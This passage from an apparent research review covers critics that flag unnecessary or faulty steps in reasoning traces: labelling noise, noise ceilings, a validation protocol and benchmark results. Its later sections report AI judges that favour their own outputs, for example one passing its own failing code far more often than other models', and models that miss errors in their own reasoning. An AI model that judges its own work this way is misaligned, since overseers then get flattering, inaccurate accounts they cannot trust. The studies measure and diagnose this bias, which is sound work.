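These are worst cases, since estimates are less noisy when the value is close to 0 or 1. For example, at a value of 0.1, 50 rollouts are enough to detect a change of about 0.17.

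In October 2026, Xiong and colleagues published an audit of how often such changes can be detected in practice, as groundwork for a method that lets a model reject its own bad steps. They took 16 rollouts at each end of a step on five sets of competition problems:

| Model | Changes between adjacent points that 16 rollouts resolved | 95% confidence interval | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
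| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 19.2–28.2% | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.3% | 0.0–9.2% | 0.051 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18.7% | 2.9–47.2% | 0.140 |

Even the average sizes may partly reflect noise. When a quantity is near 0.5, two estimates of it from 16 rollouts each differ by about 0.14 on average by chance alone.

An unresolved change doesn't mean that the step was unnecessary. Treating it that way would label at least three quarters of each audited model's steps as unnecessary, mostly because the measurement was too weak. In one Qwen3-14B trace, the estimated chance of a correct answer clearly fell overall, from 0.891 to 0.188, but no single drop between neighbouring paragraphs was statistically clear.

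Xiong and colleagues leave unresolved steps out of their training labels. That is sensible for training, but a test set built this way would contain mostly clear cases, so it should come with a count of the steps left out.

Du and colleagues pool the 50 rollouts from each step with those from neighbouring steps. They assume that the value stays level between jumps, so a level stretch of 25 steps gives 1,250 rollouts for estimating one value. To test the labels, they split the rollouts in half and checked whether steps selected with one half also qualified on the other. With pooling, 97–99% of the selected steps did, compared with 10–36% when each step was labelled from its own rollouts alone.

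The pooled method still misses smaller effects. In simulations, it found the right step for about half of the jumps of 0.15 and for 96% of the jumps of 0.3. A critic that correctly identified one of the missed steps would be marked wrong. When the simulated value climbed gradually over five steps, the method credited a single step with a jump 81% of the time. Such climbs seem to be uncommon in real traces.

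### The noise ceiling

If the ground truth contains errors, even a perfect critic can't get a perfect score. The best achievable score is called the noise ceiling. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of the 1,000 steps in the worked example at random. A perfect critic flags all 270 unnecessary steps, but the annotators label only 243 of them unnecessary. They also mislabel 73 needed steps as unnecessary. The critic's precision is therefore 243/270, or 90%, its recall is 243/316, or 77%, and its F1 is 0.83. An F1 of 0.77 against those labels would be a good score for a real critic.

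Nobody knows the true error rate in practice, so Du and colleagues estimate the ceiling by splitting the data in half. They divide the rollouts at each point into two sets of 25. One set gives an estimate of each step's advantage, which stands in for the scores of an excellent critic. They then score it in two ways:

- The conservative estimate compares it with labels from the other 25 rollouts. It tends to be too low, because both sides are noisier than they would be with all 50.
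- The optimistic estimate compares it with labels from all 50. It can be too high, because the same 25 rollouts contribute to both sides and share their chance errors.

The conservative ceiling for PR-AUC was about 0.6, so a critic that scored 0.3 would have reached about half the maximum the labels allowed. A reader who assumed the maximum was 1 would think the critic had done much worse.

A similar check for human labels scores each annotator against the others. But agreement between two people is not a strict upper limit for a critic, since the model in *AlphaDiana* agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other. These methods also detect only random error. If every annotator believes all checks are clutter, they will agree perfectly, and the estimated ceiling will be 1 even though some labels are wrong.

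### Why the final answer is a weak test

A strong model can regenerate deleted steps, so checking only whether it still gets the right answer from the pruned trace can miss cases where necessary steps were wrongly labeled redundant or irrelevant.

Suppose the filter removes a needed step from 46% of traces, and the model makes up for the missing step in 95% of those traces. If it answered 90% of questions correctly with the full traces, its accuracy would fall by only about two percentage points. On a few hundred problems, a drop that small could easily be mistaken for chance variation, even though nearly half of the traces would be missing a needed step.

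Final-answer accuracy also favors a critic that deletes nothing, because an unchanged trace leads to the same answers as before. When accuracy does fall, the result doesn't identify which deletion caused the drop.

A reviewer needs the original trace next to the pruned one, because people can't reliably spot a missing step by reading the pruned trace alone. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted several kinds of error in explanations of judgements about images. Omissions were the hardest kind to detect, both for people and for all six models tested.

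### A minimal validation protocol

A modest test can avoid most of these problems:

1. Choose one definition of "unnecessary", write it down and fix the step boundaries. Include rulings on borderline cases, such as recaps, facts restated from the question and checks that find nothing wrong. The definitions in *ATTNPO* are a useful starting point, but take out the rule that counts some wrong steps as redundant.
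2. Collect about 1,000 steps by drawing whole traces at random from the kind the critic will be used on, including traces with wrong answers. In the worked example, this measures precision and recall to within about five percentage points, or somewhat more because steps from the same trace resemble each other. With 16 steps per trace, it takes 63 traces and would cost about $950 at DeltaBench's rate. If only 2% of steps belong to the class of interest, the sample will contain about 20 of them, which is too few to measure recall well.
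3. Have three people label every step, including those the critic didn't flag. Otherwise nobody can tell how many unnecessary steps it missed. Hide the critic's labels from them, allow "undecided", and show more of the trace before asking again.
4. Use the majority label as ground truth. Report how often the annotators agreed, and score each of them against the other two for a rough idea of the ceiling.
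5. Report the critic's precision, recall and F1, along with the share of traces in which it would delete a needed step. Compare it with random flags at the same rate and with a simple rule based on a step's position and length.
6. Prune the traces and have the model answer from both versions many times, with any step that states the answer removed from both. Use problems that the model often gets wrong without a trace, so that it can't easily repair the damage. Comparing whole traces needs only two sets of rollouts for each one, and can reveal a total loss that is too gradual to detect step by step.
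7. Set the pass mark before looking at the results. If the limit is that no more than 5% of traces may lose a needed step, a sample of 63 traces can show this with 95% confidence only if the critic damages none of them.

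## How well models recognise unnecessary steps

Published tests of critics are narrower than that protocol. Most cover one kind of unnecessary step, often one inserted for the test, and scores vary widely between kinds. Large reasoning models reject almost every passage that answers a different question, but they miss many repeated steps and are only a few times better than chance at finding the steps that changed the model's answer.

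### Rambling and off-topic passages

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model. They took 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and coding and paired them with four kinds of unhelpful passage:

| Kind | How the team made it | What it might look like for Ana's problem |
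|---|---|---|
| Rambling | Combined common filler phrases by hand | "Let me break this down. First I need the smaller answers." |
| Irrelevant | Took a model's reasoning about a different question | An explanation of photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | Had a model alter the question slightly, then took reasoning about the altered version | A solution for 5 pens and 2 pads |
| Incorrect | Took reasoning with a wrong answer from an error-prone small model | A solution that prices the pens at 15 |

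Each model then judged whether the passage helped to solve the question. Accuracy was highest for rambling passages, followed by irrelevant, misdirecting and incorrect ones. The larger models were nearly perfect on irrelevant passages. All five models did badly on incorrect passages, much worse than when they solved the same questions themselves. A model can recognise rambling without reading the question, and can usually reject an irrelevant passage by quickly comparing it with the question, but it has to check the working to find a mistake.

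This task was easier than labelling the steps of a trace. Every passage in the main test was unhelpful, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The models did poorly on incorrect passages, which suggests they weren't doing this, at least for that kind of passage. The prompt also named the fault to look for, for example by asking whether the passage solved this question or a different one. The irrelevant passages came from other problems, which made them easier to spot than S3, a single true sentence about the right shop.

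In the experiment, the models acting as critics also tended to solve the problem instead of judging the text, even though the prompt told them not to. The team had to supply the opening words of the models' reasoning to keep them on the task.

### Noticing a bad passage while reasoning

Yang and colleagues then placed the same passages at the start of each model's own reasoning and let the model continue. Accuracy fell with every kind of passage, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. Irrelevant passages caused some of the largest drops, even though the models were very good at identifying them when asked.

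Larger models were worse at recovering when the irrelevant passage was short. The smallest model was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest when only the first tenth of a passage was present. Two other families of models showed a similar pattern. Size made little difference when the whole passage was present.

To find out what was going wrong, the team read 30 failures and 30 successes from the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but only to check its work on the wrong question. Among the successes, there were 16 cases where it noticed the mismatch, 9 where it returned to the right question in its final response, and 5 where it got the answer by luck.

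Telling the models to find and correct their mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the passage with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect passages and full-length misdirecting ones, but accuracy on these still reached at most about half its normal level.

A model rarely begins its reasoning with a passage about an unrelated subject, so these failures may be much less common in practice. Yang and colleagues used planted passages because unhelpful points in natural traces are hard to define and find. The gap between the two tests is still a good reason to run the critic as a separate call on the finished trace, since a model that can label unhelpful text when asked may not recognise it while writing.

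### Irrelevant steps in ordinary traces

Irrelevant steps in natural traces are subtler than an obviously off-topic passage, and they can be rare. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset built from 1,002 answers that three language models wrote to questions about general knowledge, sports and estimation. Annotators labelled each of the 3,360 steps for relevance, among other things, and found 98.6% relevant and about 47 steps irrelevant.

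The team then prompted several models, including GPT-3 and PaLM 2, to label the steps. Each model received worked examples with a balanced mix of labels, but every model still labelled nearly every step as relevant, the majority label. Labelling steps this way gives an accuracy of about 98.6%, but an F1 close to 0 for irrelevant steps.

These results are a poor guide to current models and traces. The answers averaged only 3.4 steps, and both the generators and the critics predate reasoning models. Much longer traces, like those in DeltaBench, contain far more useless material. But the small judge that Do and colleagues tested had a similar weakness: its accuracy was high but its macro-F1 was low.

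### Repetition

Lee and Yu describe two automatic measures of repetition that also predate today's reasoning models. ROSCOE, a set of metrics from 2023, includes some that compare the meaning of pieces of text. These detect obvious repetition but can miss a fluent step that makes no progress. ReasonEval, from 2024, is a trained evaluator that scores each step for redundancy as well as validity.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on nine kinds of planted faults, including redundancy. For the redundancy set, GPT-4o took correct solutions to mathematics problems and inserted steps that could be removed without affecting the solution. The set's 758 solutions average 15.3 steps, of which 2 are redundant. Volunteers checked a tenth of the whole benchmark and found over 92% of the changes correct.

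The benchmark's score, PRMScore, combines two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for accepting good steps. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, a later benchmark for medical reasoning, give the two equal weight:

PRMScore = ½ × F1 for faulty steps + ½ × F1 for good steps.

The result is usually multiplied by 100. A score of 50 may sound like half marks, but it is close to useless here because most steps are good and easy to accept. With equal weights and 2 redundant steps out of 15.3, some imaginary critics would score as follows:

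| Redundant steps caught | Good steps wrongly flagged | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (random guessing) | 42 |
| None | None | 47 |
| 20% | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 69 |
| 80% | 10% | 79 |

These are the scores that Song and colleagues report for a selection of real critics:

| Critic | Redundancy | All nine kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 68.5 | 68.8 |
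| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| o1-mini | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.0 | 67.8 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 66.8 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average of 14 open process reward models | 50.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 68.2 |

On redundancy, the open process reward models averaged less than four points above a critic that never flags anything. Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best of them overall, scored low. Developers train most of these models to judge correctness, and a redundant step is correct. ReasonEval-7B, which has a score for redundancy, did better at this than all the others. It also scored 74.5 on the biology problems and 69.4 on the chemistry problems added later. The larger ReasonEval model was worse on all three sets.

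GPT-4o scored only 57.0 at finding the redundant steps it had inserted itself, so writing a redundant step on request is evidently easier than recognising one among fifteen.

Some of the gaps in the table are less certain than they look. To save money, Song and colleagues tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on only 394 problems, of which about 48 would have contained planted redundancy. The human score of 80.2 is also rough. Three volunteers divided the nine kinds of fault between them, with 50 solutions for each, so this score appears to come from one person.

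Ordinary improvements to a process reward model don't seem to close the gap. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's redundancy score rose from 49.1 to 52.5 after further training on 12,000 pairs of examples, while its score for circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 63.2.

### Results for newer models

The 2026 results closest to this task come from *MedPRMBench*. Zheng and colleagues planted 14 kinds of fault in medical reasoning, had 86 physicians review the material, and tested nine leading models. The models scored lowest on traces with planted redundancy, averaging 64.5 compared with 70.4 across the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.0 on these traces, GPT-5.4 scored 68.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.4. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current score may be higher.

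These scores aren't comparable with those on PRMBench, although they look similar. A third of the steps in the altered medical traces are faulty, so a critic that accepts every step scores only 38.5. Some traces also contain two or three kinds of fault, and the score for "redundancy" covers every step in them.

The models were asked to judge whether each step was correct. The definition of a faulty step covers medical errors, bad logic, missing prerequisites and contradictions, but doesn't mention redundancy. A model that followed it literally would accept a step like S5, and the benchmark would count that as a miss. The low scores may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the models' ability.

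Zheng and colleagues trained a model with only 8 billion parameters on separate examples from the same benchmark, and it scored 87.5 on the traces with redundancy. This suggests that a model can find redundant steps once it has learned to treat them as faults. But the model may also have learned to recognise signs of planted text, in which case it would do worse on natural repetition.

### A measure that needs no reference solution

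Lee and Yu inserted five kinds of unnecessary step into solutions to grade-school problems and tested critics on them. To check the insertions that GPT-4o wrote, they read 30 of each kind. Nearly all were valid, except for the steps split into tiny pieces, where 4 of 30 failed. The next table gives the share of steps that each critic kept. A good critic would keep few inserted steps and most original ones.

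| Step | ReasonEval-34B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | CAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 78% | 84% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 73% | 89% | 2% |
| Step split into tiny pieces | 76% | 91% | 20% |
| Circular reasoning | 38% | 87% | 2% |
| Irrelevant remark | 3% | 90% | 16% |
| Original steps | 91–96% | 95–96% | 48–58% |

ReasonEval-34B removed almost every irrelevant remark but kept most of the exact copies, even though a simple text search would find them. The Qwen model, which judges correctness, kept nearly everything.

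CAID (context-aware information density) is Lee and Yu's own measure. It needs no reference solution, no training and no large model. Using a small embedding model, E, and a small language model that measures perplexity, CAID calculates four quantities for each step:

- similarity to the previous step = cos(E(step), E(previous step))
- relevance = cos(E(step), E(question))
- information density = log(perplexity of the step) / length of the step
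- progress = 1 − cos(E(trace before the step), E(trace including the step))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. CAID marks a step for deletion if it is very similar to the previous step or too dissimilar from the question. It marks a step for merging with its neighbour if the step has low information density or makes little progress. It keeps the rest. The threshold for progress falls as the trace goes on, because later steps tend to change the overall meaning less.

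The perfect result on exact copies came from an easy test. A copy placed right after its original has a similarity of 1, so CAID can hardly miss it. Natural repetition often comes much later than the original step. In the puzzle trace from *ARBOR*, 20 steps separated a result from its re-derivation, and the first of CAID's four quantities would not compare them. Irrelevant remarks can also share the question's vocabulary. For example, S3 mentions a shop and items for sale, so it might well pass the relevance test.

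CAID also flagged about half of the original steps. Lee and Yu argue that this is mostly justified, because 98.5% of those flags were for merging and only 184 steps were flagged for deletion. In one of their examples, the trace works out the figure 4 for a child, and a later step adds little by restating it as a $4 ticket. Merging such steps is a reasonable way to tighten the writing, but a critic that can only label steps "keep" or "delete" would mark all the flagged steps for deletion.

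In one test, a language model rewrote its traces according to CAID's labels and answered again with the final result removed. On grade-school problems, the rewritten traces used 31% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.1%. Deleting half the steps at random saved a similar number of tokens but reduced accuracy to 66.7%. Using labels from two process reward models instead saved only 6–7% of tokens, because those models flagged so few steps.

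Merging was essential to this result. When Lee and Yu instead deleted the steps that made little progress, accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points, so the steps flagged as redundant were still contributing to accuracy. CAID seems more useful for finding wordy passages to rewrite than for labelling steps to delete.

### Steps that changed the answer

In the hardest test, Du and colleagues checked whether critics could predict from the text how a step affects the model. They first measured this effect, called the advantage, by resampling.

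The two self-checks in their geometry trace show why this is difficult. Both begin with "Alternatively, maybe", but the earlier one, about a possible error in the problem setup, had no effect, while the later one, about the coordinates of point A, made the model's answer far more likely. The later one is more specific, which might hint to a careful reader that it mattered. To know that, though, the reader would have to check the coordinates, find the wrong sign, and judge whether the model would have found it anyway.

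Such steps are also rare. They made up about 2% of a small model's steps with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on.

Du and colleagues tested four Qwen models as judges, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step from that response, and rated how much the step changed the chance of reaching the response's final answer. A critic in ordinary use doesn't have the correct answer.

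Even so, the judges did poorly. The best one, Qwen3.6-27B, reached a PR-AUC of 0.065, which is roughly three times the score expected from random ranking (about 0.02) but only about a ninth of the noise ceiling (about 0.6). The smallest judge scored 0.021, no better than chance.

Judges also did better when asked directly how much a step changed the probability of reaching the answer than when they estimated that probability after each step and the team subtracted neighbouring estimates. With subtraction, judges of every size performed at chance level. Most steps change the probability very little, so small errors in the two estimates can easily exceed the true difference between them.

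### Training a critic on measured effects

Du and colleagues also trained critics from the same four models, using the resampled probabilities as targets. Training helped a lot, but mainly on responses with wrong answers, where the critics reached a PR-AUC of 0.28–0.30 on held-out problems, about half the ceiling. On responses with right answers, they reached only 0.065–0.10, or 10–20% of the ceiling.

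A reviewer with time to read only the 0.5% of steps that the critic ranks highest would find that, in responses with wrong answers, 55–60% of those steps were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 62%. In responses with right answers, the share would be 8–16%, against a ceiling of 72%.

The evidence that mistakes are easier to recognise than good ideas is weak. With thinking mode off, the small model often reached a wrong answer only in the step that stated it, so a critic can learn to flag the final step without evaluating the reasoning. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the scores.

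A second analysis supports the same conclusion. It measured each step's effect on the chance of reaching the correct answer, rather than the model's original answer. The critics' scores on right answers were at least as far above chance as their scores on wrong ones. But the critics did worse overall, with a PR-AUC of 0.028–0.092 against a ceiling of about 0.6.

All of these generators and judges were small or medium-sized open models. Most of the results come from a generator with 1.7 billion parameters, though one with 8 billion gave a similar pattern. The untrained judges improved with size, so a much stronger model might do better than any of these. But that improvement may have a limit, since the trained critic with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well on the main measure as the one with 27 billion.

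Many steps with no measured effect are still ordinary parts of the argument, so a low score on this test doesn't mean a critic is bad at finding redundant or irrelevant steps.

### What the text can reveal

A critic needs only the question and the trace to recognise off-topic text or repetition, so the low scores for repetition probably come from how developers train and prompt critics. Encouragingly, the 8-billion-parameter medical critic learned to find planted redundancy from fewer than 14,000 example traces.

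Causal importance is different because the text may not contain all the information needed to judge it. Suppose a weak model and a strong model both write Ana's six steps, word for word. S1 raises the weak model's chance of reaching 28 but not the strong model's. A critic that reads only the trace must give S1 the same label in both cases, so one label will be wrong.

A critic could do better with information about which model wrote the trace and how that model usually behaves. The trained critics could have learned this from their training data, which came from the model whose traces they judged, but they still fell far short of the ceiling on right answers. A larger training set or a better method might extract more of the information, so this result doesn't prove that it is absent. Some of it may exist only in the generator's internal activations, which a critic reading the text doesn't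 receive.

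## Whether models judge their own reasoning worse than another's

A model checking its own work has the same tendencies that produced the reasoning, so it may miss the faults it is most likely to make. The relevant measure is how often a model flags its own faults. Its average score as a critic doesn't show this, because most benchmarks mix faults from many sources.

Suppose a model gets the price of the pads wrong in 10% of its traces. A critic that catches 80% of these mistakes leaves them in 2% of traces. If the model catches only 20% of them when it judges its own work, they remain in 8%. A weaker critic that catches 60% would leave them in 4%, so it would be a better choice here than the model itself, even if it scored lower on a general benchmark.

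A self-critic could miss its own faults for several reasons. In shared ignorance, the model lacks the knowledge to see the mistake in either role, as when it misreads the price of the pads. In commitment, the model could recognise the mistake but carries on from what it has already written. In self-preference, it rates the step more favourably because the step is its own. Moving the mistake around helps to tell these apart:

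| Cause | Caught while the model continues its own trace? | Caught in a new call with the author hidden? | Caught when another model makes the same mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ignorance | no | no | no |
| Commitment | no | yes | yes |
| Self-preference for a familiar style | no | no | yes |

A failure can have more than one cause. Scoring a step repeatedly averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias or a misreading that recurs every time.

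### Finding a mistake and fixing it

The worry became prominent in 2023, when Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models revising their reasoning without outside feedback could make it worse. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. If it then corrects 3 wrong answers but changes 5 right ones to wrong, it ends up with 88 right.

In the same year, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues reported in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!* that models were poor at locating a mistake but could correct it once given its location. In Ana's trace, correcting "the pads cost 5" takes one multiplication, while finding it requires checking every step without wrongly rejecting the correct ones.

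These results predate today's reasoning models. They also don't show whether a model misses an error because it can't recognise that kind of error or because the error is in its own text.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by putting the same error in different places. In one condition, the error is in the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. In the other, it is in the user's message. When the question is 1 + 1 and the model's answer already gives 3, the model may simply stop, but it corrects the same claim when it comes from the user. The measure is

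blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of recovering the right answer falls when an error appears in its own output instead of the user's message. For example, a fall from 60% to 21% is a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to ones that language models had made in mathematics solutions. Because the models often corrected the same errors in the user's message, a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

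Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models evidently could correct themselves but didn't without a cue.

Tsui found that the blind spot was small in reasoning models and sometimes negative, meaning that they corrected their own output more often than the user's. The same model can behave either way depending on its mode. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning thinking mode on raised it to 89.4%.

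Training data seems to explain much of this blind spot. In ordinary training sets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", but in two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 per example. When Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples from one of these sets, its blind spot shrank by 76%, although most of the examples were not about mathematics.

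The experiment changes two things at once, since the model continues a half-written answer in one condition and starts a new one in the other. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the error's role in the conversation and makes no claim about authorship. The planted errors also weren't the model's own. In a separate test, Tsui moved errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They must have known enough to catch those, but they may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or are generally weak at finding errors.

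*From Architecture to Output* (2026) also found little evidence of commitment in factual errors. Changing a fact that the model had already stated reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. This drop is weak evidence of commitment because a false replacement worked about as well as a true one, and the models mostly didn't know the facts when asked separately. Only 1 of 111 errors met the paper's test for commitment, which required both a successful repair and evidence that the model knew the fact.

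When a model labels its own finished trace in a separate call, it receives the trace as input, much like the error in the user's message. Commitment should therefore matter less than when a model corrects itself as it writes. Models showed the same difference with planted irrelevant thoughts, which they could recognise when asked but often followed in their own reasoning. Ignorance and self-preference can still affect self-critique in a separate call.

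### DeltaBench

DeltaBench (He et al.) tests critics on mistakes that reasoning models made naturally. It uses 1,236 long traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces average 4,418 tokens and cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, one per subtask. Annotators then labelled whether each section was correct, whether it helped to reach the right answer, and whether any reflection in it worked.

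On average, 27% of the sections in a trace were not useful, and 67.8% of the reflections were useless. Both shares may be higher than in ordinary traces, because the team sent annotators traces that automatic checks had marked as probably wrong. A reflection also counted as effective only if it led to the right answer, so even a sensible doubt may have counted as useless if the trace ended in a wrong answer.

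The critics had to list every section that contained an error. He and colleagues calculated F1 for each trace and averaged the results:

| Critic | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (best process reward model) | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
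| o1-preview | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| o1-mini | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9% |

Even the best critic missed over 40% of the faulty sections, and most of its flags were wrong. Reasoning models were no better than ordinary ones. o1-preview often assumed that a trace was correct without examining it, and small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output tended to answer the question instead of criticising the trace. Prompted critics also did worse on longer traces. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

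He and colleagues also compared how well the three generators found errors in their own traces and in each other's. All three did worse on their own, and DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, at 36%. The 36% is presumably a relative drop, since DeepSeek-R1's overall F1 was 28.4%. If it scored 30% on other models' traces, it would score about 19% on its own.

The team sampled the traces by subject and generator but does not report matching them for difficulty. Calculation errors, which were the easiest for most critics to detect, made up 17.9% of QwQ's errors but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 therefore had more easy errors to find in QwQ's traces than in its own, and any other critic would have had the same advantage with QwQ's traces.

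But the difficulty of the errors alone can't explain why all three models did worse on their own traces. If it were the only cause, the model whose errors were easiest to spot would have done better on its own traces than on the others'. Some of the gap could still be due to chance.

A fair comparison has to cancel out both the critic's skill and the difficulty of each author's errors. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ find these shares of the errors in each other's traces and their own (the numbers are invented):

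| Critic | DeepSeek-R1's errors | QwQ's errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 40% |
| QwQ | 30% | 30% |

On average, the critics find 25% of their own errors and 35% of the other model's. Each average includes each critic once and each set of errors once, so differences in the critics' skill or the errors' difficulty cannot explain the 10-point gap. DeepSeek-R1's errors are harder to find, so its raw gap of 20 points overstates the problem. QwQ should have done worse on those errors than on its own, so its raw gap of zero hides the problem.

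If a gap remains after this comparison, missing knowledge could explain it without any self-preference. A model is more likely to lack the knowledge needed to spot its own errors than another model's, because it already failed to avoid its own while solving the problem. This alone could produce the pattern in DeltaBench.

### Hard items and the case for self-preference

Studies of self-preference often have a model choose between its own answer and another model's. A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so researchers now look at cases where the model's own answer is known to be worse. But a model that got a question wrong probably finds that question hard, so it may be close to guessing when it judges an answer to it, no matter which model wrote it.

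Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If s is the probability that the judge chooses an answer over the better one, then

self-preference = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer).

On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MATH-500, four of the judges gave these results:

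| Judge | Test | Chose its own wrong answer | Chose another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 points |

The apparent self-preference disappears for Llama 3.1 8B, but more than a third of it remains for Llama 3.3 70B. In 37,448 comparisons reproducing four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

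Using another model's wrong answer could introduce a new difference, because the judge may favour its own answer when that answer matches how the judge sees the problem. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's, and got similar but noisier results. They conclude that self-preference exists but is much smaller than earlier work suggested, and that larger models tend to show more of it.

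The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had 12 models judge whether outputs met individual requirements, which a program could check. For programming problems, each requirement was a test that the code had to pass. They then calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

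A ratio of 1 means a judge passes its own failures at the same rate as other models' failures. On the programming problems, most judges had ratios between 1 and 2.5, but gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 6 and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it must have passed few of the other models' failures. This makes a high ratio easier to reach. For example, passing 20% of its own failures and 1% of the others' would give a ratio of 20.

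Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, to check whether GPT-5's failures were just harder to judge. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14, 15 and 7 in three of the four groups. This grouping accounts for outputs that every judge finds hard, but not for cases where the same misunderstanding affects both GPT-5's answer and its judgment. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem, it can write code that fails a test and then pass that code because it misreads the problem again. If the other judges easily spot the fault, the output still counts as easy to judge.

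The ratio measures how often a judge misses its own faults. A value this high is a reason to be wary of self-critique, such as GPT-5's verdict on its own code, whether the cause is misreading or favouritism. But the effect depends on the task. When the same judges checked whether simple instructions were followed, such as a ban on commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.5.

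### When the quality is equal or the author hidden

Comparing answers of equal quality also avoids the problem of hard items. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two separate models score answers to 100 everyday requests. They paired answers with nearly equal scores and measured how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer, whichever order the answers came in. As a baseline, they measured how often the judge chose a given answer when both came from other models.

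Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Some of these preferences may reflect taste, because the two scoring models' ratings determined which answers counted as equal. Since a judge's bias can run in either direction, an average over many judges is of little use for predicting how a particular judge will behave.

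In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 items for a story from a fixed list of 200 events, characters, settings and styles, then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

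Judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described it as their own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. All ten judges showed this effect, regardless of who had actually made the selection. So telling a critic that it wrote the trace may create a bias that wasn't there before.

Labels have similar effects in two tasks that don't involve finding faults. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models judging moral dilemmas stuck to a view more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement, though the effect was much weaker in newer models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) finds that a model's preferences in word association can follow the identity it is given. When given a false identity, GPT-4o assigned every positive word to Gemini in three of the four versions of the test.

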